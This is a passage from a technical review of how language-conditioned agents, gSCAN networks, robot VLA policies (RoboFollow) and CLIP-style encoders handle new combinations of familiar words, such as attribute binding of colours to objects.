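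They then picked one combination at random, orange ducks, and removed the roughly 23,000 episodes that contained one, whether or not anyone had mentioned it. Ducks of other colours and other orange objects stayed in. They asked the trained agent to "lift an orange duck" in rooms that also contained ducks of other colours, and asked it "what colour is the duck?" when the only duck was orange. It did almost as well as an agent trained on all the data.

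The agent had to use the word "orange" to choose between the ducks. It had less need for the word "duck", because the researchers didn't add orange distractors of other shapes, although some rooms may have contained them by chance. The result also covers only one combination, and the agent used for comparison was far from perfect. Human judges rated the group's best agent as successful in 57% to 59% of episodes.

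In a simpler experiment in the same playroom, the researchers trained an agent on about 40,000 human demonstrations of putting a named object on the bed. When the agent only imitated the movements, it learned to pick things up and put them on the bed, but it chose the objects at random. It improved when the researchers also trained it to judge whether an instruction matched what it saw.

Copying movements accurately was also a poor predictor of success on the group's wider set of tasks. Agents that learned only from demonstrations predicted a person's next action better than agents that also practised in the playroom, but they were worse at following instructions.

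### Fewer pairs and more choices

With two objects in the room, an agent that guesses is correct half the time. In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) made guessing less effective by offering four objects. They also trained the agent on only 20 of the 25 pairs formed from five colours and five shapes, and held out the other five. The agent reached an average reward of 9 out of 10 on the training pairs after about 67,000 episodes, and on the held-out pairs after about 95,000. An agent can therefore learn to identify unseen pairs without a two-way choice or a training set of nearly 100 pairs.

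However, this agent received the colour and the shape as two separate codes, so it never had to work out which word named the colour and which named the shape. When the researchers replaced the codes with the output of BERT, a language model trained only on text, the agent didn't reach the same standard on held-out pairs within 200,000 episodes. With the text part of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, it reached that standard in about 73,000 episodes.

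An agent that had learned only from pairs did poorly when given a single word, such as "blue", and asked to find a blue object of any shape. Its average reward was between 0 and about 3, depending on the objects, and further training on pairs made its performance worse. Teaching single words first prevented this. An agent can therefore handle new pairs without being able to use each word on its own. Hermann and colleagues didn't test for this in the agent they trained only on pairs.

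Relations between objects are harder to learn. In the follow-up *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments*, Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025) taught agents phrases such as "few yellow cubes" and "green capsule on red cube", again with four choices. The agents followed 76% to 79% of held-out phrases, close to the 80% at which the researchers had stopped training. But an agent given all eight prepositions at once still performed at chance after 3.5 million episodes. Training succeeded only when the researchers introduced the prepositions in stages.

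Agents that learn by imitation have had more trouble, though the evidence is hard to interpret. In *FOSSIL*, McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) trained agents to pick up or move objects in a version of BabyAI, using pixel images. On unseen colour-shape pairs, agents that copied expert demonstrations succeeded 17% of the time. Agents that also learned from flawed demonstrations, with feedback on each mistake, reached about 70%. But elsewhere the paper reports nearly identical scores labelled as familiar tasks, so the weaker agents may have been bad at the tasks whether or not the pair was new. Grounded SCAN, a grid-world test of recombined words, also gave less encouraging results than the DeepMind rooms.

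All these experiments varied the objects' positions. Hermann and colleagues placed them at random, and Lin and colleagues put the target in any of four positions. An agent that learned to associate "red ladder" with the left side of the room would have done no better than chance, so training favoured looking for the ladder. Robot demonstrations often keep a named object in nearly the same place, which makes the instruction shortcut possible.

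## Grounded SCAN and RoboFollow: tests that recombine familiar words

In 2020, a year after DeepMind's agents combined colours and shapes almost perfectly, a grid-world test called grounded SCAN (gSCAN) gave much worse results for the same ability. Within about two years, researchers had nearly solved the parts of gSCAN that depend on finding the right object. RoboFollow, released in September 2026, tests whether robot policies can follow new combinations of familiar words, and all nine policies in its first evaluation did badly. Agents in gSCAN receive a symbolic description of every object and train on many layouts, whereas RoboFollow policies receive camera images and train on layouts that hardly change.

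### The gSCAN commands

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) places circles, squares and cylinders of four colours and four sizes in a 6-by-6 grid. A command has a verb ("walk to", "push" or "pull"), a description of one object and sometimes an adverb, as in "walk to a small red circle cautiously". The description always names a shape and may add a colour, a size or both. The network receives the command and the starting grid, then produces the whole sequence of actions, such as "turn left, walk, walk". It learns from about 368,000 demonstrations, which pair each command with 177 different grids on average. A test answer counts only if every action is correct.

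For each cell of the grid, the network receives a list of numbers, with a separate entry for every colour, shape and size, rather than an image. It therefore doesn't have to recognise these properties visually. Most of attribute binding is also done for it, because the properties of one object arrive together in one cell.

Three of the tests depend on choosing the right object:

- Yellow squares. In training, a yellow square is the target 16,725 times, but the command always calls it "the square", "the small square" or "the big square". At test time the command includes the word "yellow".
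- Red squares. In training, a red square is never the target, though red squares often appear in the background. At test time the target is always a red square.
- Small circles. In training, no command uses "small" for a circle of size 2, though some call it "big". At test time it is the smallest circle in the grid and the command calls it "small". A network that has learned "small" as a fixed size will fail.

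Three other tests require new action sequences instead. In one, the target is south-west of the agent, which never happens in training. Another uses the word "cautiously", which appears in only one training demonstration. The last combines "pull" with "while spinning", a pairing that never appears in training.

Ruis and colleagues first tried a network with an LSTM for the command and a convolutional network for the grid. It was correct on 98% of ordinary test commands, but on only 55% of commands with yellow squares, 24% with red squares and 35% with small circles. The yellow-square result had a standard deviation of 39 points across three training runs. On the action tests it scored 0% for the south-west, 0% for "cautiously" and 23% for pulling while spinning.

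### Wrong objects and wrong action sequences

Scoring the exact action sequence doesn't distinguish going to the wrong object from making mistakes on the way to the right one. Ruis and colleagues therefore looked at the network's attention weights, which control how much each grid cell contributes to the next action. On ordinary commands, the target had the largest weight in 94% of episodes. Among the network's errors, the target had the largest weight in only 0.08% of cases with yellow squares and 4% with small circles, so these errors seem to come from choosing the wrong object. When a command for a small circle also gave its colour, the network was correct 53% of the time. In these cases the grid contains two circles of the named colour, so the network seems to have found the colour and guessed the size.

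Evidence is mixed on whether the network's errors with red squares came from choosing the wrong object. The target had the largest weight in 47% of the errors, and *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal, 2022) argues that this figure fits poorly with the conclusion that the network could not identify the target. Other evidence suggests that the network did choose wrong objects. When the command said "red square" without a size, the network succeeded 8% of the time, while choosing an object at random and walking to it correctly would succeed 17% of the time. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (Gao, Huang and Mooney, 2020) shows one such error. The target was a small red square, but the network's attention was on two small blue squares and it went to one of them. Unlike red squares, blue squares had been targets in training.

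In the south-west errors, by contrast, the network usually attended to the correct cell but walked all the way west or all the way south and never made the turn. A later network also tended to find the object in the two adverb tests. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) found that it finished at the target's position in 98% of the "cautiously" trials and 88% of the spinning trials, even though it almost never produced the correct sequence in the "cautiously" trials and did so in only 22% of the spinning trials.

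### How later networks found the right object

Ruis and colleagues first tried data augmentation, in which a program makes new training examples by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts. This raised the red-square score to 79%, but 83,887 of the added examples had a red square as the target, so that target was no longer new to the model. The yellow-square score fell to 35%.

Gao and colleagues changed how the network represents objects. Each object's representation starts as a list of its own properties and is updated over four rounds with information from every other object. The command determines how much weight each exchange has. A circle's representation can therefore include the fact that the other circles are larger, which the network needs to interpret "small". When the researchers removed these exchanges, the score for small circles fell from 87% to 50%, and the score for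 yellow squares from 99% to 44%. The full network's scores on red squares and small circles still varied widely across its six training runs.

Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding*, gave each word its own small network and connected these networks in the order given by a parse of the command. Each network passes on only a map of the grid showing where to look. In "small yellow circle", the "circle" network marks all the circles, "small" keeps the small ones and "yellow" narrows the choice to the target. If the agent goes to the wrong object, an engineer can see which word's map was wrong. However, the best version used a parser based on the grammar that generated gSCAN's commands. With an off-the-shelf parser that groups words into phrases, the red-square score fell from 68% to 40%.

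Neither design was necessary. Qiu and colleagues used a transformer, a general-purpose network that relies on attention, and applied attention in both directions between the words and the grid. It had no parser and no special links between objects, yet it scored at least 99% on all three object tests. Without the two-way attention, it scored between 31% and 43%. Sikarwar and colleagues then improved the transformer slightly and tested the effect of adding the target's location to the command.

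| Test (% of sequences correct) | First network | Exchanges between objects | One network per word | Transformer, 2021 | Transformer, 2022 | 2022 transformer, given the target's location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares | 55.0 | 99.1 | 94.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Red squares | 23.5 | 80.3 | 67.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Small circles | 35.0 | 87.3 | 76.8 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Target to the south-west | 0.0 | 0.2 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
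| "Cautiously", one example | 0.0 | not tested | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pulling while spinning | 22.7 | 33.6 | 21.0 | 22.2 | 22.9 | 23.4 |

On the three action tests, the network fails just as often when it is given the target's location (last column), so it must be failing at the action sequence.

The success on the object tests required a lot of data. Qiu and colleagues found that most scores dropped sharply with less than about 40% of the demonstrations. Even that 40% is roughly 145,000 demonstrations, for a vocabulary of about 20 words.

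### Harder distractors in ReaSCAN

The original object tests were also easier than they looked. *ReaSCAN* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2021) checked how often an agent needed both colour and shape to find the target. In the yellow-square test, it needed both in only 62.7% of cases. Colour alone was enough in 25.2%, shape alone in 10.6%, and either one in 1.4%. The red-square test had nearly the same weakness. The same problem arose in the DeepMind rooms.

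ReaSCAN fixes this with new commands and grids. In its yellow-square test, every grid contains squares of other colours and yellow objects of other shapes. Many commands also include a relation, such as "the blue circle that is in the same row as the small green square". On these tests, the network by Gao and colleagues scored 92% for yellow squares and 42% for red squares, while the 2022 transformer scored 99.6% and 93.1%. The network had scored 80% for red squares on gSCAN, but the two datasets' tests differ in more than their distractors, so the drop has several possible causes.

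In both gSCAN and ReaSCAN, most networks did worse on red squares than on yellow ones, possibly because training includes red squares only as objects to avoid. A network may therefore learn that a red square is never the target. Its errors would then come from that wrong rule rather than from a failure to combine "red" with "square".

Sikarwar and colleagues also found a test in which the training data made the wrong object a reasonable choice. In the test commands, a second relation describes the object mentioned in the first. The target might be a red square in the same row as a blue cylinder "that is in the same column as a green circle", so the cylinder must share a column with the circle. In training, a second relation always followed "and" and applied to the target. The transformer succeeded on only 27% of the test commands. When the researchers replaced the "that is" before the second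 relation with "and", its predictions stayed the same 93% of the time. It had apparently been treating the two phrases as equivalent and looking for a red square in the same column as the green circle, which nothing in training ruled out. After the researchers retrained the transformer on both kinds of command, it was correct on 86% of commands with a third nested relation, which it had never encountered.

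### What the symbolic grid contributed

To find out how a transformer combines a colour with a shape, Sikarwar and colleagues trained a very small one, with a single layer and a single attention head, to point to the object named by a phrase such as "red cylinder". They then worked out its calculation. It gives each grid cell $i$ a score of approximately

$$L_i \approx 2 + \sum_{j \in C} \alpha_{ij} s_j,$$

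where $C$ is the set of words in the command, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight between cell $i$ and word $j$, and $s_j$ is the size of that word's contribution. A term is large only if the word matches a property of the object in the cell. The red cylinder gets two large terms, a blue cylinder or a red circle gets one, and a green square gets none. The network picks the cell with the highest score.

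This amounts to counting matches, and it worked every time on colour-shape pairs that the researchers had held out of training. For a pair that had appeared only as a distractor, they first had to change the training data. It solves the problem of combining words, but it depends on an input that already lists "red" and "cylinder" as separate properties of one cell.

A flaw in ReaSCAN's input can hide which colour belongs to which object. ReaSCAN includes large boxes that can contain other objects, and when an object sits in a box's top left corner, the cell's list is the sum of the two objects' lists. A red circle in the corner of a blue box and a blue circle in the corner of a red box both produce "red, blue, circle, box", so the network can't tell them apart. Giving the box its own entries for colour and size raised the score on one test involving boxes from 73% to 86%.

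The transformers were given every object's exact properties when they solved the object tests in gSCAN and nearly solved the equivalent tests in ReaSCAN. Ruis and colleagues expected that using images would only make the task harder. Sikarwar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, noting that natural images mix properties that the grid keeps separate.

### RoboFollow's training scenes

In RoboFollow, a simulated two-armed robot handles simple objects such as blocks, balls and bowls. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine pretrained policies on 75 tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each. Seven were VLAs, and two were related models that also predict how the scene will change. The tasks cover four subjects: relations between objects, properties of objects, constraints on the robot's route, and simple logic such as "not" and "if".

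A policy should not be able to guess the task from the scene, so Guo and colleagues gave most starting scenes many possible tasks. The 75 tasks share six starting scenes, which have 16, 16, 16, 16, 7 and 4 tasks. By the formula given earlier, the scene entropy is

$$H = \frac{64 \times 4 + 7 \times 2.807 + 4 \times 2}{75} = \frac{283.65}{75} = 3.782 \text{ bits},$$

where 64 is the number of tasks in the four scenes with 16 each, and 4, 2.807 and 2 are the base-2 logarithms of 16, 7 and 4. This is as much uncertainty as a choice between about 14 equally likely tasks. The figure for LIBERO is 0.880 bits, or fewer than two tasks. That is an average over four suites, however, and LIBERO-Goal alone comes close to RoboFollow with 3.322 bits.

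High scene entropy prevents the scene shortcut, because a policy that ignores the instruction can't determine which of 16 tasks to do. But it doesn't prevent the instruction shortcut, because object positions normally differed by only 1 to 2 cm between demonstrations with the same arrangement.

### Four levels and two scores

The tests have four levels, which Guo and colleagues do not intend as a strict order of difficulty:

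- L0 uses the training instructions and the training layout.
- L1 keeps the instruction and exchanges the positions of objects, which makes it a position swap.
- L2 keeps the layout and describes the target with a new combination of familiar words.
- L3 changes both.

In the scene that tests object properties, a training instruction might call a small red cube "the rightmost cube". At L2 the robot has to pick up the same cube in the same place, but the instruction calls it "the red cube". This closely resembles the yellow-square test in gSCAN, which also gave a familiar target a new description. Every movement the robot needs appeared in training, so a missing skill can't explain a failure.

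Guo and colleagues divide each task into up to three stages, such as approaching the right object, carrying out the action and finishing cleanly. At each stage, a policy earns Intent credit for attempting the right thing and Execution credit for succeeding. Finishing is worth 20% of the total, and a policy loses part of that credit if it goes on to do something the instruction didn't ask for. An Intent score of 32 therefore doesn't mean that the robot went to the right object in 32% of trials. The score is also based only on movement, so it can be low either because a policy mistakes a blue cube for a red one or because it pursues the wrong goal.

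### Results for object properties

The table gives Intent scores for the object-property scene. The lower rows come from separate experiments in which Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the policies on that scene's 16 tasks alone.

| Policy | Tasks in fine-tuning | L0 | L1: objects moved | L2: words recombined | L3: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 75 | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, empty instruction | 75 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 19.3 |
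| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 16 | 93.6 | 75.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, instruction amplified by 1.2 | 16 | 55.9 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, instruction amplified by 1.5 | 16 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 28.6 | 24.6 |
| Policy built on Qwen3-VL | 16 | 67.9 | 6.3 | 31.1 | 14.8 |
| Same, with practice questions about the scene | 16 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 0.0 |

The row with the empty instruction is a control. At L0, removing the instruction lowers the score from 100.0 to 16.6, so $\pi_{0.5}$ uses the words. At L2, the full instruction raises the score by only nine points over the empty one. The policy evidently learned what to do for each training instruction, but gained little from the same words in a new combination.

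Its score of 77.5 at L1 is much better. To reach that score, it must often have located the object in its new position, which a policy that had only memorised movements could not do. But the result depends on the type of description. In the scene that tests spatial relations, with phrases like "the block to the right of the red ball", the score of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 99.1 to 45.5 when objects moved, and that of the older $\pi_0$ fell from 98.2 to 0.0.

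Poor execution explains little of the decline at L2, where the Execution score for object properties was 24.6, not far below the Intent score of 32.4. Some other policies did poorly even at L0. OpenVLA-OFT had an Intent score of only 28.9 on the training tasks in this scene, so its low scores at the other levels are weak evidence of poor generalization.

### Remedies that failed

Guo and colleagues first suspected the vision-language model inside the policy. They wrote 20 questions about the objects in the scene, and the fine-tuned model in $\pi_{0.5}$ answered three correctly. A stronger model, Qwen3-VL, answered 19 correctly. But when they built a policy on Qwen3-VL and fine-tuned it on the robot tasks, it scored 31.1 at L2 and only 6.3 at L1. Continuing to train it on questions about images, to preserve its earlier abilities, did not help. This policy also had a different action component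 from $\pi_{0.5}$ and did much worse on the training tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better vision-language model. It does show that a policy can go to the wrong objects even when it is built on a model that answers questions about the scene almost perfectly.

Another remedy, *classifier-free guidance*, amplifies the effect of the instruction. The policy computes one movement with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference. Guidance lowered scores at every level. Guo and colleagues suggest that in a scene with 16 possible tasks, the movement computed without an instruction is little more than a guess, so the difference is mostly noise. LangForce, a training method meant to tie movements more closely to the instruction, did not help either.

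Changes to the fine-tuning data had small effects. Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised the L2 score from 33.5 to 37.8. Using five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised L3 from 41.5 to 53.0 but left L2 almost unchanged, at 32.0 compared with 31.6. Longer training raised the L0 score from 86.4 to 93.6, while the L1 score fell from 79.2 to 75.7.

Guo and colleagues also ran a small trial with a real robot. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with training instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones. In one attempt at "the red cube", it tried to pick up the blue cube. The two sets contained different tasks, so the overall gap is only suggestive. The gap remains among instructions to pick something up, where the model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with training instructions and 6 of 30 with new ones.

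### Understanding or narrow fine-tuning

In the real-robot trial, the eight fine-tuning instructions use "red" only in the phrase "the larger red object". A policy could treat "red" as part of that object's name and still follow all eight, so the fine-tuning data alone can't teach it that "red" is a colour that also applies to a cube. The policy has to learn that in pretraining and retain it through fine-tuning.

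The gSCAN networks had no pretraining, but their demonstrations used "red" with circles and cylinders, in many positions and among many distractors, which separated the word from any one shape or layout. The RoboFollow policies had 800 demonstrations for the object-property scene, nearly all with the same layout. They may therefore have failed because fine-tuning damaged or bypassed word meanings that the pretrained model had, or because the model never connected those meanings to the robot's movements. Neither explanation implies that a VLA with more varied training would fail in the same way.

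Other work suggests that success on new combinations depends heavily on which combinations a robot trains on. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, trained a simulated robot to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. They kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and varied how many tasks the demonstrations covered. Every training set included every object, container and button. The robot succeeded on under 1% of unseen combinations after training on four tasks, 24% after eight, and 82% after 16. In another experiment, they chose 16 tasks in which every pair of choices, such as a particular object and a particular container, appeared exactly once. The robot succeeded on 78.2% of the unseen tasks, nearly matching the 78.6% overall success of a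 robot trained on all 64.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a policy that succeeded on only 0.4% of unseen combinations, and one demonstration per task raised its success rate to 54.7%. They conclude that the policy already had the necessary skills but could not select the right ones when the instruction was unfamiliar. Their robot combined separate choices of object, container and button, whereas "red cube" combines two properties of one object, so the result may not carry over to RoboFollow's L2. It does show that a policy can perform poorly on new combinations of familiar parts because of which combinations its training included.

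Guo and colleagues limit their conclusions to policies fine-tuned in their setup. They say that broader data might help, and note that the developers of a newer model, $\pi_{0.7}$, report better instruction following after training on more diverse data. RoboFollow uses simple objects and short tasks, and they have not established that its results carry over to other simulators or to more complex tasks on real robots. They varied the number of demonstrations, the wording and the length of training, but not the number of layouts. Testing the effect of more layouts would require training layouts that differ from those in the test.

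## CLIP-style encoders that attach colours to the wrong objects

The gSCAN networks were given each object's colour and shape, but a robot with a camera needs an *image encoder*, a network that extracts such information from pixels. Many robots use the encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or from SigLIP, a later Google model of the same type. Both learned from captioned images on the web. They reliably detect that a picture contains a key, a ball, something red and something blue, but they are poor at distinguishing "a red key and a blue ball" from "a blue key and a red ball".

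### How contrastive training works

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each outputs a single list of numbers, called a vector or *embedding*. Contrastive training gives matching images and captions similar vectors:

1. The training program draws a batch of images with their captions.
2. The image encoder turns each image into a vector, and the text encoder turns each caption into a vector of the same length.
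3. The program measures the similarity of every image to every caption, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
4. It adjusts both encoders so that each image becomes more similar to its own caption and less similar to the others in the batch.

For a batch of $N$ pairs, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right],$$

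where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity count. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for an image, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for a caption. SigLIP instead judges each image-caption pair separately, as a match or a mismatch.

If an image shows a red key beside a blue ball, the other captions in the batch might describe a dog on a beach or a plate of pasta, so an encoder that registers only "red, blue, key, ball" will still pick the right caption. It has to match each colour to its object only if the batch also contains "a blue key and a red ball". In that case, an encoder that ignores the pairing gives both captions a probability of 1/2, and its loss on that choice is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If a share $p$ of batches contain the swapped caption,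 ignoring the pairing adds only $0.69p$ to the average loss. For one batch in 10,000, that is 0.00007, so learning attribute binding would barely reduce the loss.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, propose much the same explanation, and one of their results supports it. They gave CLIP synthetic images of two objects, each with a correct caption and one with the colours swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption between 50% and 58% of the time, which is close to chance. After they fine-tuned it with swapped captions in every batch, it was almost always correct.

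### Two rooms with the same vector

Suppose an embedding is simply the sum of one vector for each concept in the picture. A room with a red key and a blue ball and a room with a blue key and a red ball then have the same embedding:

$$(v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{key}})+(v_{\text{blue}}+v_{\text{ball}}) = (v_{\text{blue}}+v_{\text{key}})+(v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{ball}}).$$

If the four vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the query "red key", $v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{key}}$, has a dot product of 2 with both rooms. Rewording the query can't help because both rooms have the same vector, so a robot choosing which room to search would have to guess.

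Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define exactly what such an embedding lacks. Let $F$ record which features a scene contains, such as red or key, and let $O$ record which objects it contains, where an object is a combination of features. The binding information in an embedding $Z$ is

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O\mid Z),$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects, in bits, and $H(O\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once one knows $Z$. A stricter version, $I(O;Z\mid F)$, leaves out anything that follows from the features alone. If the two rooms are equally likely, a list of their features leaves one bit of uncertainty, because both rooms contain red, blue, a key and a ball. The summed embedding resolves none of that bit. An embedding that distinguished the rooms would resolve all of it.

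### Binding within each encoder

CLIP's embeddings are not pure sums of this kind. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes to name the colour of one object in a two-object scene, choosing from eight colours. For scenes of rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders, the probes were correct 96% of the time using CLIP's image embeddings and 100% using its text embeddings.

A probe that knew only which two colours were present could score 50% by guessing between them, so the 12% expected from random guessing is too low a baseline. As a control, the researchers trained encoders to register which colours and shapes were present without pairing them. Probes on those encoders still scored 66% for images and 85% for text, so the image result is more convincing than the text result.

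If both embeddings contain the pairing, CLIP may fail because its two encoders represent it differently. To test this, Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and multiplied the text embedding by a single matrix $A$ before the comparison:

$$\langle f_{\text{image}}(x),\, A f_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle.$$

The matrix, trained with swapped captions, raised the share of correct choices on the rendered shapes from 58% to 95%. The gains on real photographs were smaller, from 63% to 69% on a test of attributes and from 62% to 74% on a test with swapped words.

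The same three researchers were less optimistic in a later paper, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026). They found that CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene is close to the sum of two vectors, one for each object. Each vector contains something beyond the object's colour and shape. When the researchers subtracted the colour and shape parts from image embeddings, probes could no longer identify colours and shapes separately (accuracy fell from 94% to 5%) but still identified whole objects 85% of the time.

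CLIP might construct this extra part by a general rule or store it separately for each combination. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding from a list of the colours and shapes in a scene, then tested them on objects left out of the training. The predicted embeddings usually contained the right colours and shapes, but for image encoders they contained the right objects at most 20% of the time, however large the network. They conclude that CLIP has in effect memorised its combinations. If so, its two encoders share no rule that would make them agree about a new one. Other kinds of predictor gave similar results, though a rule that none of them could learn might still exist.

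The two studies tested different things, which may explain how one matrix could nearly repair a model that had memorised every combination. The 2025 test of the matrix was not meant to cover new combinations of colour and object. The probes probably weren't tested on new ones either, since a probe can't learn to answer "red" for a cube without examples of red cubes. Only the other objects shown with the red cube can have been new. The matrix may therefore repair familiar combinations and still fail on a key in a colour that keys rarely have.

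Uselis and colleagues also trained small CLIP-style models from scratch on synthetic scenes of up to two objects, and these did learn to bind. With 400 possible objects, a model had to be trained on about half of them before it could recognise the rest. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was usually enough. In the largest setting, with 125,000 objects, performance rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share increased from 30% to 40%. In the main experiments, the models received scenes as lists of symbols and so did not have to separate objects in an image, but the researchers report similar results with pixels.

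The models that succeeded had embeddings that fit a simple formula with products in it. In one version, a scene of objects with colours $c_i$ and shapes $s_i$ has the embedding

$$\sum_i \left(u_{c_i}+u_{s_i}\right) + \sum_i v_{c_i}\odot v_{s_i},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry (the published formula also gives each position in the scene its own $v$ vectors). The first sum is the same for the two rooms in the example. The second is not, because $v_{\text{red}}\odot v_{\text{key}} + v_{\text{blue}}\odot v_{\text{ball}}$ generally differs from $v_{\text{blue}}\odot v_{\text{key}} + v_{\text{red}}\odot v_{\text{ball}}$. A variant that multiplies across both objects fit best. Fitted to CLIP, it recovered colours and shapes but almost no objects.

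These results bear on an older doubt that any shared space of images and text could work. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) lists conditions for a perfect space and checks whether they contradict each other. For instance, two pictures of the same objects in different colours should be closer to each other than to pictures of other things, yet each should match its own description best. Uselis and colleagues' models recognised concepts and objects in the same space, so one space can support both abilities. Uselis and colleagues did not test location and negation, which are also on the list.

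### What is lost when patches become one vector

A CLIP-style image encoder divides the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. *Pooling* then combines these vectors into the single embedding that the model compares with text. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) tested whether pooling loses the information about which colour belongs to which object.

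The experiment used an unmodified SigLIP encoder, which divides a 384-by-384-pixel image into 729 patches. Each image contained one target, a circle or triangle 14 pixels wide in one of three colours, among 10 to 50 distractors. Some distractors shared the target's colour and others its shape. A probe got credit only if it correctly identified the target's colour and shape in both the original image and a second version, in which the target had swapped its colour or shape with another object. The swap didn't change how many objects had each colour or shape, so counting them could not help.

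The researchers compared pooled embeddings with a *foveated* readout, which learns to give a few patches most of the weight before combining them. To find an upper limit, they also gave a probe only the patches at the target's true location. In a second test, they used photographs and asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the animal above and the animal below. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison on pictures of 18 coloured shapes with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions.

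| Test | What the score measures | Pooled or summary vector | Learned weighting of patches | Patches at the true location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coloured shapes, SigLIP | both versions correct | 3.2–3.5% | 93.5% | 99.3% |
| Objects in photographs, SigLIP | both questions correct | 3.8–4.3% | 17.0% | 33.0% |
| 18 coloured shapes, DINOv2 | binding information recovered | 48.5% | 92.2% | not tested |

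Guessing would score 2.8% in the first test, so the pooled vectors were almost useless there. The small size of the target was not enough to cause this, because every readout was at least 99.6% correct when the target appeared alone. Michalkiewicz and colleagues explain the failure as dilution. If a change to the target affects $M$ of the $N$ patches, and the average change in those patches is $\Delta\bar{x}$, averaging all the patches reduces it to

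$$\Delta z \approx \frac{M}{N}\,\Delta\bar{x}.$$

SigLIP's patches are also 14 pixels wide, so the target touches at most four of the 729 patches, or about 0.5%. The average also includes every change in the distractors.

The results for photographs are weaker. Even with the true location, the probe answered both questions correctly only a third of the time. The researchers attribute this largely to inaccurate boxes and to objects with several colours.

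Koishigarina and colleagues, by contrast, found a good deal of binding in pooled CLIP embeddings. A linear probe could detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes with more than 80% accuracy, even with 35 objects. But the probe only had to decide whether the red sphere was present, and there were only two types of distractor. When they asked for the colours of particular objects, accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes. A pooled embedding seems to preserve the pairing of colour and object for a few prominent objects but lose it as more objects are added.

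Results also depend on the type of probe. From DINOv2's summary vector, a linear probe recovered less than 1% of the binding information beyond what the features already gave, while a probe that could multiply pairs of entries recovered 38%. Probes can also have some success even when the encoder is untrained. In Uselis and colleagues' study, they identified objects 71% of the time from the image embeddings of a network with random weights.

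There are therefore two separate faults. Pooling can discard the information that pairs each colour with its object, as it did in DINOv2, which was trained without captions. Contrastive training can also leave the image and text encoders unable to compare whatever pairing information survives.

### Robots that search with CLIP

How much either fault matters to a robot depends on what the robot compares with the phrase. Gadre, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *CoWs on Pasture*, built a family of simulated robots called CLIP on Wheels (CoW) that differ mainly in this respect. A CoW explores a room and maps it with a depth camera. When something in view matches the named object closely enough to pass a threshold, the CoW drives to it and stops. None of the CoWs in the table below was trained to navigate.

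The Pasture benchmark includes descriptions such as "small, red apple". In half of these tests, the room also contains a second object of the same kind that looks different, such as a green apple. A trial succeeds if the robot stops within a metre of the correct object with it in view.

| What the robot compares with the phrase | Plain name | Description | Description, with a look-alike in the room |
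|---|---|---|---|
| Whole view, with captions such as "a plant in the top left" | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Nine crops of the view | 20.3% | 13.3% | 8.6% |
| Heatmap of the pixels that raise CLIP's score | 15.2% | 11.9% | 9.7% |
| Objects found by OWL-ViT, a detector built on a CLIP-like model | 26.7% | 26.4% | 19.4% |

Matching against the whole view hardly worked, even with plain names, so those scores are weak evidence about colour. The better systems did worse when there was a look-alike. OWL-ViT's success with apples fell from 11 of 30 trials to 3, but its success with televisions rose from 4 to 8, so the figures for individual objects are unreliable.

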